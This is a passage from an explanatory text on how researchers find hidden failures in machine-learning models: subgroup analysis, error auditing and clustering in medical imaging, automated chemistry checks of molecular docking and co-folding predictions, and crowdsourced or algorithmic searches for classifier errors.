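They applied this to a model for detecting hip fractures that had an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had classed as subtle. Going by these rates, about seven of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, so cervical fractures made up 13% of all fractures but more than half of the misses.

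Another test used MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. A program that ranks gaps by size would put this one above the gap for chest drains, but judging which gaps are dangerous takes medical knowledge. The researchers thought the MURA gap was unlikely to matter to patients, because worn joints are rarely an unexpected or urgent finding. They suspect that radiologists often leave such findings out of their reports, which would explain why only 60% of the joint disease cases were labeled "abnormal".

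Expert labels can also reveal failures that an evaluator would miss by dividing the results only by patients' demographics. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify suspicious areas in mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses.

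Schema completion is limited because experts can only label what they think of, and they can't label everything. New treatments can also change how the images look. Because the drain is not a type of collapsed lung, a radiologist listing types of the disease could easily have left it out.

### Reading the model's mistakes

Error auditing starts from the model's output. A radiologist reviewed the X-rays the model had got wrong and saw that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest drain. The team then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set as having a drain or not, and scored the model separately on each group.

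This took less labelling than a full list of subgroups would have, and the radiologist didn't need to suspect drains beforehand. A reviewer without medical training might also have noticed that the tube was missing, but might not have known that it was the treatment, and so wouldn't have realised that the model was failing on the most dangerous cases.

The method depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern, which may not happen, especially when the affected group is rare. If a test set contains four cases of an unusual condition and the model misses all four, the errors may look like unrelated mistakes among hundreds.

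### Automatic clustering

The third approach uses a program to look for the groups. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers just before its final answer, and images that the network treats alike have similar lists. A standard method called *k*-means sorts the lists into *k* clusters, each around its own centre. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this separately for the images under each label, with *k* from 2 to 5. For each *k*, they looked only at clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

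The researchers could check the clusters against groups they already knew about. If the clustering works, groups the model handles badly should fall mostly in the high-error cluster, and groups it handles well should fall mostly in the low-error cluster.

| Group | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drains, among collapsed lungs | 17% | 84% |
| Bears, among photographs of carnivores | 36% | 6% |
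| Metal implants, among abnormal bones and joints | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative disease, among abnormal bones and joints | 12% | 8% |

The clustering program separated the images with drains very well without any label for them. It failed on the bone and joint images, despite the large difference in AUC between implants and worn joints. Clustering can only find a group if the network's internal numbers for those images happen to differ from the numbers for the rest.

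Even the success with drains is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers already knew to count drains. The program sorted the X-rays into two groups, one with more errors than the other. Someone still has to look through the groups and work out how they differ, and this experiment didn't test whether a radiologist who had never heard of the drain problem would have done so. The sorting probably would have helped, since a group in which five out of six patients have a drain is easier to interpret than a mixed set of errors.

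Developers can also use the clusters without interpreting them. Hazy Research (2020), a group at Stanford, described a method that finds clusters and then trains the model to improve on those where it performs worst, without knowing beforehand what they contain. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such training methods usually assume some information about the groups, and that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the records developers have.

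Some later models don't have the gap. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial chest X-ray model in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which the trapped air builds up pressure. The model did about as well in every subgroup they checked as in the whole test set. This is good evidence that thorough training can prevent the failure, but the researchers had to choose the subgroups, so the result can't rule out a weakness in one they didn't check.

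### Finding failures without a radiologist

Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT has a method that doesn't require listing subgroups or reading through errors. It starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers train many models on data from one site and test them at another, the models that do best at the first site usually also do best at the second. Many took this to mean that shortcuts are rare in practice, since a model that relied on them should do well at the first site and badly at the second.

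Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the new data where the order is reversed. An invented example with three models and six X-rays from a second hospital shows how this can happen:

| Model | Accuracy at first hospital | All six X-rays | X-rays 5 and 6 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4 right | 0 right |
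| B | 80% | 3 right | 1 right |
| C | 70% | 2 right | 2 right |

The models keep their order when scored on all six X-rays, but the best model overall does worst on the last two. A person could find that pair by hand among six X-rays, but the researchers had up to 146,722 images to choose from, so they wrote a program called OODSelect to do the search.

The program needs a table of results in which *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if model *i* classified image *j* correctly and 0 if it didn't. It gives each image a number *s*ⱼ, which is 1 if the image is in the selection and 0 if not. The accuracy of model *i* on the selected images is then

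$$b_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

For a selection of a given size, the program searches for the values of *s* that minimize the correlation between these accuracies and the models' accuracies at home. Correlation ranges from 1, when the two sets of accuracies rise together exactly, to −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises. There are too many possible selections to try them all, so the program lets each *s*ⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, gradually adjusts all of them in the direction that lowers the correlation, and adds a penalty if the selection is the wrong size.

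A search this flexible could easily find a pattern by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on a separate set. Randomly selected images showed the usual positive correlation. The images that most models got wrong usually showed little correlation or a weaker negative one, so the program wasn't just selecting hard cases.

Researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the original four collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.85 across all these images, but −0.46 on a selected subset of 55,000.

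Ghassemi describes the results more strongly in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages match the largest selections in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower, from 250 of 3,929 sketches of objects and animals (6%) to the 55,000 X-rays (about three-quarters). But at a correlation of −0.3, accuracy on the original data accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the selected images, so the best model on the original data may well not be the worst on the selected images.

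Her description fits smaller selections of the X-rays better. For 30,000 of them, or 42%, the correlation was −0.99, so the order of the models was almost exactly reversed. Even so, a hospital couldn't use this correlation to estimate the harm, because it measures the order of the models and not the number of extra errors.

### What the selection leaves unexplained

OODSelect returns a list of images but doesn't explain why the better models fail on them. The researchers could suggest a reason only where they had medical records to compare. In the chest X-rays, 68% of the selected images were labeled with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. The two sets also differed in sex, race, and how often medical devices were visible. These differences are modest, and none identifies a feature that the models were using.

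Salaudeen and colleagues then tried using other models to describe the selected images. One model wrote captions for the images, a second proposed descriptions that might fit the selected ones better than the rest, and a third scored the proposals. For wildlife photographs, this gave plausible descriptions such as frost and motion blur. But for everyday photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, one description was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call the method inconsistent and doubt that every shortcut can be put into words, because models can use features that people don't perceive.

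Wrong labels are another possible cause. If an X-ray shows an abnormality but is labeled "no finding", a better model is more likely to detect the abnormality and be marked wrong. The program would then select the image as a failure of the better models. Comparing the selections with generally hard images doesn't rule out this cause. The four collections used for training differed in their annotation guidelines, so disagreements over labels are quite likely. A radiologist could check by rereading a sample of the selected X-rays.

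The method also depends on earlier medical work, since the program needs a diagnosis for every image to fill in its table. It takes a lot of computing too, with up to 4,200 models for one dataset. But it can find failures in data with no labels for sex, equipment or type of disease, whereas most general slice-finding programs need such labels to define their groups.

The reversal also disappeared when the researchers tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and were not trained specifically for these tasks. For chest X-rays, the models that did better on the original collections also did better on the selected images, with a correlation of 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the images may have been in the models' training data, or all of the images may have been equally new to them.

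### Race in X-rays

Radiologists know of no reliable sign of a patient's race in a chest X-ray, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can infer it. The researchers used self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the study's preprint, describes models trained to predict race from three collections of chest X-rays. They identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each model on the other two collections, so the models weren't relying on one hospital's practices.

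A more worrying experiment used a model trained only to detect disease. The researchers replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a diagnosis, with a new layer trained to predict race from the same numbers. They froze the rest of the network, so the new layer, called a probe, tested what information the network already contained. The probe's AUC for Black patients was 0.86.

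The researchers then tested explanations that a doctor might suggest. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and disease labels alone reached 0.61 at most. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the images to hide this, but the models still predicted race with an AUC of 0.96. They also divided the X-rays into nine squares and trained models on one square at a time. For six of the squares, the models told white patients from others with an AUC above 0.8. Models could even predict race from some filtered images that no longer looked like X-rays to the radiologists on the team.

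Five radiologists examined heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the predictions, but no part of the body stood out consistently. No one tested whether radiologists could identify race from the X-rays, so the claim that they can't rests on general clinical experience. The claim is plausible, since the researchers couldn't identify the signal even when they used the models to look for it.

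The probe doesn't show that the disease model used race in its diagnoses, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. The new layer could extract information about race only after training on race labels. If a model makes more mistakes on Black patients, a radiologist checking its work could not tell from the images which patients were at risk. An analyst with the patients' recorded race could find the problem by comparing error rates, as with the speech recognisers. According to Banerjee and colleagues, as of 2021 the public regulatory documents for approved products did not break results down by race.

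Medical knowledge did help raise the question. Earlier studies had found that imaging models performed worse for some racial groups. This was odd if X-rays contained no sign of race, but only people who knew what radiologists can and can't see would have noticed.

The finding may not apply to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions generalized poorly to other institutions. The researchers think the models were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can predict race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

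Collecting more X-rays from under-represented patients should help where a model does badly for lack of examples, but it won't help if the labels reflect worse diagnosis of some patients. Leo Anthony Celi, one of the researchers on the X-ray study, says in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* that collecting this data "is not a panacea", because a model trained on every group can still reproduce existing disparities.

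### Generated images for doctors to describe

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried to combine statistical methods, which can find failures that nobody can explain, with the judgment of doctors, who can explain only what they can see. They studied classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, was published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

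The audit uses counterfactual images. A generative model redraws a picture of a skin lesion so that the classifier's output changes, while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. If the classifier labeled the original harmless and the new version melanoma, whatever changed between them must have affected the result. Dermatologists then compare the two pictures and describe the differences in medical terms.

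If the lesion has become darker and more uneven, a dermatologist would recognise this as a reasonable sign of melanoma. If the skin around it has changed instead, the classifier is probably using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that the classifiers relied on patterns of pigment that dermatologists use too, but were also influenced by the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

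The dermatologists didn't have to guess in advance what might go wrong, as they would in schema completion, or spot a pattern among hundreds of errors. Unlike OODSelect, they also provided a description that a developer can test. A developer who suspects colour balance can adjust it in real photographs and count how often the diagnosis changes. This check matters because the generative model may alter several things at once, and a dermatologist may describe the most noticeable change when a different one affected the classifier.

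Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests that the same approach could work in radiology and pathology. It would work well for chest drains, because a radiologist would immediately notice a tube appearing in the redrawn X-ray. Race would be harder to identify this way, because the generated images would have to exaggerate the signal enough for a radiologist to see it, and the radiologist would then have to name something that medicine has never described.

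## Molecular docking models and the automatic checks that chemists wrote

In drug design, researchers have written software that checks predictions for some of the things an expert looks for. The software can check any number of predictions, whereas the dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit had to look at the redrawn pictures themselves.

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. A docking program predicts the position and shape, or pose, that a small molecule, called a ligand, will take in that pocket. Chemists use poses to pick candidates from large libraries of molecules and to decide how to improve the candidates they already have.

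### What the distance score measures

To score a pose, researchers line it up with a measured structure, usually from X-ray crystallography. They then calculate the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a kind of average distance between the predicted and measured atoms:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance between the two positions of atom *i*, and *N* is the number of non-hydrogen atoms. By convention, a pose is a success if its RMSD is at most 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.

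This is a loose standard for the shape of a molecule, because two bonded carbon atoms are only about 1.5 Å apart. If a model moves each of them 0.5 Å away from the other, the bond becomes 2.5 Å long, which is chemically impossible. But even if every other atom were equally far out of place, the RMSD would be only 0.5 Å.

*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) gives an example from Uni-Mol, a neural network. Its pose for one ligand (entry 1OPK in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures) has an RMSD of 1.5 Å, which counts as a success by the usual rule, but some of the bonds are too long for a real molecule.

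Older docking programs don't produce impossible molecules, because their designers built in chemical constraints. The programs take bond lengths from a realistic starting structure, turn the ligand only around bonds that can rotate, and penalise overlap with the protein. The distance between the ligand's predicted and experimental positions was therefore a reasonable score for these programs. Developers of neural networks kept this score, although some of the new models could produce impossible molecules.

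### Turning chemistry into software

PoseBusters is a free program that tests whether a pose is chemically and physically plausible. These are its main checks:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles | no more than 25% outside the normal range |
| Aromatic rings, such as benzene's | every atom within 0.25 Å of a flat plane |
| Carbon-carbon double bonds | the same, for the two carbons and their neighbours |
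| Chirality (left- or right-handed form) | same as in the real molecule |
| Gap between ligand and protein atoms | more than 75% of the sum of their radii |
| Overlap with the protein | less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume |
| Energy of the ligand's shape | at most 100 times the average of 50 computed shapes |

Two molecules can have the same atoms and bonds but be mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. This property, called chirality, matters because a drug's mirror image may not fit the protein.

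Little of this chemistry was new. The three researchers work in a statistics department, and an existing chemistry toolkit, RDKit, does most of the calculations. Their contribution was to decide which properties to test and what limits to set, and they chose limits that nearly all the measured ligands in two test sets meet. For energy, earlier researchers had suggested a maximum ratio of 7, which 95% of ligands in a larger collection met. Buttenschoen and colleagues allowed a ratio of up to 100, which rejects only one measured ligand from each test set but also accepts more strained poses.

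They ran five neural networks and two classical programs on the Astex Diverse set, a standard collection of 85 protein-ligand structures. The results for five of the seven show how much the checks changed the ranking:

| Program | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | neural network | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | classical | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | neural network | 59% | 6% |
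| AutoDock Vina | classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | neural network | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock scored best on distance alone but came third once the checks were included. Only five of TankBind's 50 apparent successes were possible molecules. The developers of all five networks had based their claims to beat classical docking entirely on RMSD.

Developers can also use the individual checks to see where a model fails. Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong, TankBind got the chirality wrong, and EquiBind tended to put the ligand partly inside the protein. Uni-Mol and TankBind were the only two models that generated their own bond lengths instead of copying them from the starting structure.

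The networks' training data included many of the Astex structures, so Buttenschoen and colleagues assembled 308 newer ones. Counting only poses that passed every check, Gold got 55% of these right, Vina 58% and DiffDock 12%. Most of DiffDock's failures here were poses in the wrong place, which the ordinary distance score would have detected in any test on unfamiliar structures.

A force field, a set of equations for the forces between atoms, could repair many of the impossible poses. A program uses these equations to move the atoms step by step until the energy stops falling. One Uni-Mol pose improved from 2.0 Å to 1.1 Å and then passed every check. Even after this repair, the best network did worse than the classical programs on the new structures.

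### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of the protein and the ligand together, an approach called co-folding. Unlike the classical programs, it doesn't need a measured structure of the protein. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, it placed 80.5% of ligands in the second version of the PoseBusters set within 2 Å, and 93.2% when it also received the location of the pocket.

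In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) train AlphaFold 3 to recover measured structures after adding random noise to the atoms' positions. When the noise is small, the network mostly learns to correct local details such as bond lengths. As a result, AlphaFold 3 doesn't need the carefully tuned penalties for impossible shapes that the previous AlphaFold needed during training.

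So far this supports Sutton's argument for general methods over built-in knowledge, but the developers reintroduced some chemistry when they selected the output. For the PoseBusters test, AlphaFold 3 generated 25 poses per structure and ranked them by confidence. The developers divided a pose's ranking score by 100 if the ligand had the wrong chirality or clashed with the protein. Even with this penalty, 4.4% of the chosen poses had chirality errors.

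Later developers have gone further in both directions. Boltz-1x, an open-source model, steers each pose towards physical plausibility while generating it. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a new architecture and a large amount of synthetic training data. On a benchmark of recent structures, Pearl's success rate was 85.9% within 2 Å, and 85.2% when the poses also had to pass the checks. The checks therefore lowered Pearl's success rate by less than one percentage point, compared with 25 points for DiffDock on the Astex set.

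Pearl's scores count a structure as solved if any of five poses is right, which overstates the model's reliability for a chemist who needs one answer. On structures from the PoseBusters set, Pearl scored 84.7% this way, 40% higher in relative terms than the 60.4% for AlphaFold 3's single top-ranked pose. With one randomly chosen pose per structure, Pearl scored about 65%, which cut its relative lead to 8%.

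It is hard to say how much of the improvement in these models came from data. In an experiment with a smaller version of Pearl, accuracy rose steadily as the developers added up to 582,065 synthetic structures. But physics-based programs had generated those structures, so the extra data also contained knowledge of physics. The experiment also measured accuracy only by distance. Dobles and colleagues hypothesize that the architecture also helped.

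The simple errors have not quite disappeared. In *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026), about 90% of structures had a pose that passed every check, and a common failure was atoms that should lie flat around a bond but didn't. The researchers also found that PoseBusters had wrongly rejected some accurate poses in which the ligand was bound to a metal ion. Such binding can bring atoms closer together than the general rule allows. Someone who knows this chemistry can recognise these false alarms, which a developer who sees only the pass rate will count as model errors.

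### Changing the pocket

A model can predict a plausible pose near the measured position without having learned why the ligand binds. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether models had learned this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* by changing the protein so that the ligand should no longer fit.

Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and gave the altered protein to AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in its binding pocket.

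| Replacement amino acids | ATP bound in simulation | Where the four models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | in the pocket |
| Glycine, the smallest | 42% | in the pocket |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | in or near the pocket |
| Ones with dissimilar properties | 0% | in the pocket |

Substituting glycine removes most of what holds ATP in place, and Masters and colleagues count the unchanged poses as a failure. Their simulation makes this debatable, because ATP stayed in the emptied pocket 42% of the time. The other two changes are better evidence, because several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms and ATP never stayed bound in the simulations.

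To run the test on more proteins, the researchers turned their idea of a dissimilar amino acid into a formula, much as testers of language models turn a suspicion into a template for a program to fill in. The Miyata distance, *d*, compares two amino acids by polarity (*p*) and volume (*v*):

$$d^2 = \frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{(v_1 - v_2)^2}{\sigma_v^2}$$

The σ terms are standard deviations, which put the two differences on the same scale. Because each amino acid's replacement was based on this distance, a program could alter all 285 structures in a standard collection. Among AlphaFold 3's high-confidence predictions, 78% matched the measured pose before the changes, and between 42% and 52% still matched it afterwards, depending on the type of change. The researchers ran simulations only for their individual examples, so some of these unchanged poses may be correct, especially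 with glycine.

The likely cause is the way the models use related proteins. Before making a prediction, most of them search databases for similar sequences and structures. Changing a few amino acids barely affects the search results, so the network gets much the same information as before. The network also has to place the ligand somewhere, so a low confidence score is the user's only sign that the ligand may not bind at all.

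In another test, the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with groups carrying up to three positive charges. The pocket is also positively charged, so it should repel these groups. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the ligand out, but the other two models hardly moved it. PoseBusters would probably have passed the poses, because they had no clashes or distorted shapes and it doesn't check whether the charges of the ligand and the protein attract or repel.

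The experts' expectations were sometimes wrong. When they added one methyl group to glucose, the model Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its binding pocket, and they praised this as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the altered glucose stayed bound 81% of the time. This fell to 6% only when they added a second methyl group.

### Similarity to the training data

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, looked for failures without changing any molecules. They built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended, and measured how closely each one resembled the training structures. Their score combines how similar the two binding pockets are with how much the poses of the new and training ligands overlap. Choosing this measure required knowing how ligands bind,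 but a program can calculate it for any new structure.

The accuracy of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models fell significantly as structures became less similar to the training data. The problem was worst for ligands that appeared in only one pocket in that data. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses.

An average over the benchmark would hide much of this. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page scores the similarity of 2,073 of the structures from 0 to 100. Only 182 score below 30, and 1,470 score 50 or more. A model could fail on all 182 of the least similar structures and still get 91% overall.

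Models that memorise may still be useful for new drugs. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three models on ligands whose poses researchers measured after the models' training cutoff. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured poses. All 557 ligands bind to the same coronavirus protein, so this is good evidence about new ligands but not about new proteins.

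Newer models also do better on unfamiliar structures. IsoDDE, which Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026, solved 50% of the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, compared with about 23% for AlphaFold 3, according to Dubach. The company has kept it private, and Scientific American reports that developers of open-source tools can only guess how it got its results. 新智元's *10年太慢！顾全全团队叫板Dario* (2026) reports that by November a newer model, NovaAtom-Lite, had overtaken IsoDDE on another benchmark.

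Tests like these need structures that no model has trained on, and a program can't produce the measurements behind those structures. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, describes a release of 717 new ligand-bound structures for this purpose.

### Errors outside the checks

Once the checks are written, running them takes almost no effort. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) used them in an analysis of 13,396 sets of 25 poses (about 335,000 in total), far more than chemists could inspect by hand.

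A pose can pass every check, lie within 2 Å of the right position and still mislead a chemist. Dobles and colleagues show one in which inosine, a small molecule, has shifted slightly in the protein's pocket. The RMSD is 1.54 Å, but the pose misses all the key interactions. In other poses, a ring has flipped over and no longer forms an important bond. Dobles and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 1 Å. On 111 structures from their company's own projects, the stricter limit reduced Pearl's success rate from 62% to 36%.

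The gap was larger for sugars. In *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods*, Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues (2026) inspected 900 AlphaFold 3 predictions for 15 chains of linked sugars and found errors in 85.8%. Most had the wrong chirality, which PoseBusters does check. AlphaFold 3's developers had reported their 4.4% error rate without breaking it down by kind of ligand. Researchers who later checked chirality with RDKit concluded that sugars were rarely affected, although others found errors when they inspected two sugar chains by hand. Sugar chains have many chiral centres, and each can be wrong. If every centre had an independent 5% chance of error, a molecule with 25 of them would have a 72% chance of containing at least one error.

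The 85.8% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because many of the predictions were for sugars alone or with proteins that don't bind them. AlphaFold 3 made fewer errors when it was given the right protein.

Boltz-1x, which uses physical steering, reduced the share of faulty predictions to 22.6% and chirality errors to 1%. But the share of sugar units with an improper overall structure rose from 0.9% to 22.1%. Another remedy, which describes the links between sugars explicitly, removed all the chirality errors in the researchers' test but deleted an atom from the end of every chain. PoseBusters compares molecular formulas, so it should catch a missing atom. Luthfi and colleagues suspect it misjudges other features of sugars, because its designers set the limits using other kinds of ligand. They know of no robust automatic test for sugars and still recommend inspection by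 hand.

Developers now also use the checks to guide the design of new molecules. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) describes an AI agent for drug discovery that receives a list of the checks each molecule failed. The share of checks passed can also serve as a reward for the program that generates the molecules. This reward is based on only 12 checks of the ligand by itself, so a molecule that overlaps with the protein can still receive the highest reward.

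## Experiments that compare people and programs at finding model errors

People who knew medicine or chemistry found the failures in the X-ray and docking cases, but nobody tested whether people without that knowledge would have found them too. Several experiments come closer to testing this. In each, people or programs search for a model's errors, and the researchers count what they find.

### Paying people to find confident errors

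Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe an early experiment of this kind in *Beat the Machine* (2011). It used two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The worst mistake for such a classifier is to pass an objectionable page as harmless, and random sampling hardly ever finds such mistakes. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss.

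The researchers therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for pages that would fool the classifiers. Workers got a token payment for submitting pages and a bonus of up to 50 cents for a page that fooled a classifier. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Student interns then checked the submissions.

Getting the rules right took several attempts. When every error earned the same bonus, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easy to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In the final version, workers looked for only one kind of error in each task.

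For comparison, reviewers followed the usual procedure of checking a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. In most of the errors in the random sample, it was already unsure. The errors that workers found also followed patterns, since a new model trained on some of them could classify the others well. That model did badly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods found different failures.

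These percentages don't measure the workers' effort. Workers saw the classifier's result immediately and could drop a page before submitting it, so the 27% partly reflects this screening. But workers with no special training still found confident misses, which the usual procedure rarely finds. They probably didn't need training, because most adults can recognise hate speech and have some idea where to look for it.

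Google tried a similar approach with photographs. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) announced a public challenge, CATS4ML, in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*. Entrants searched a large public collection for pictures that image classifiers would get wrong. An entry scored if human raters disagreed with the average answer of several models. The labels were mostly everyday words such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse".

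*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge in which ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of a picture and a label. At least 19 raters judged whether each label fitted its picture. For 38.5% of the pairs, the raters couldn't reach a two-thirds majority either way. Of the 6,564 pairs with a clear majority, 72.8% were misclassified by at least one of six Google classifiers and 710 by all six. This means about 45% of all submitted pairs exposed a clear error in at least one model. The challenge had no control sample, so we can't tell how much better this is than picking photographs at random.

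The raters' disagreements show that recognising an error can be hard even when the subject is familiar. For one drawing, two-thirds of the American raters accepted the label "bird", most of the Canadian raters rejected it and all of the Indian raters were unsure. They disagreed about whether a drawing counts as a bird. That depends on what the label is for, so an ornithologist couldn't have settled it.

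Sometimes the useful knowledge comes from belonging to a culture rather than from professional training. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* describes a later competition that invites people from various countries and cultures to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. One entry was "person swimming with sharks in red water". Entrants know things about their own societies that a development team elsewhere may not.

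### Letting a program choose what to check

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used a program to search for a model's errors, and people only supplied the correct labels. They illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in these pictures, so the classifier can rely on colour alone. It then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence.

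The program starts with all the pictures the classifier confidently labelled "cat". It doesn't require information about how the classifier works or what its training data were.

The program first divides the pictures into groups, each with a short description, such as certain patches of colour and texture. It chooses descriptions so that pictures in the same group look alike and have similar confidence scores, while different groups are as unlike as possible. For example, white dogs might form one group and white cats another. If the errors have a systematic cause, most of them should fall into a few groups.

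The program then has to decide which groups to check, because every check costs a person's time. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The program checks one picture from each group. After that, it always draws from the group with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here *ū*ᵢ is the average reward from group *i* so far, which is the share of checked pictures that were errors, minus a charge for the cost of checking. The number of checks is *n*ᵢ for the group and *n* for all groups together. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so the program doesn't give up on them too early. In this invented example, checks are free:

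| Group | Checks | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.77 = 0.87 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 + 1.73 = 1.73 |

The program draws from C next, because two checks are too few to rule the group out. If two more checks in C find no errors, its score falls to 1.24 and the program moves to A, which by then scores 1.38. The researchers' version also gives less weight to old results as a group runs out of pictures.

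On the cat and dog pictures, this search beat checking pictures at random, checking those the classifier was least sure of, and checking those least like the training data. But no people took part in these tests, because the datasets' stored labels supplied the answers. The researchers had also created most of the failures by removing groups from the training data.

The program can only find errors among the examples it receives, whereas a paid worker can find a new web page. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods. A program generates simple rules that approximate the model's confident decisions, and crowd workers look for exceptions to each rule.

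### Describing the errors in words

Later programs are also designed to describe what the errors have in common, which researchers call slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents one that works in three steps.

Domino turns text into vectors, as the meaning-based scores for transcripts do. It also turns pictures into vectors, so that a photograph of a racing car ends up close to the words "racing car". It then looks for clusters of pictures that have similar vectors, the same correct label and the same prediction from the model. One cluster might contain similar-looking cars that the model failed to recognise. Finally, Domino describes each cluster with the phrase whose vector is closest to it, a step that was left to a person when the X-ray errors were clustered.

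Domino's clusters for "car" on a widely used image classifier included photographs taken inside cars and photographs of racing cars. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* notes that a driverless-car maker might not care about car interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would certainly care about racing cars.

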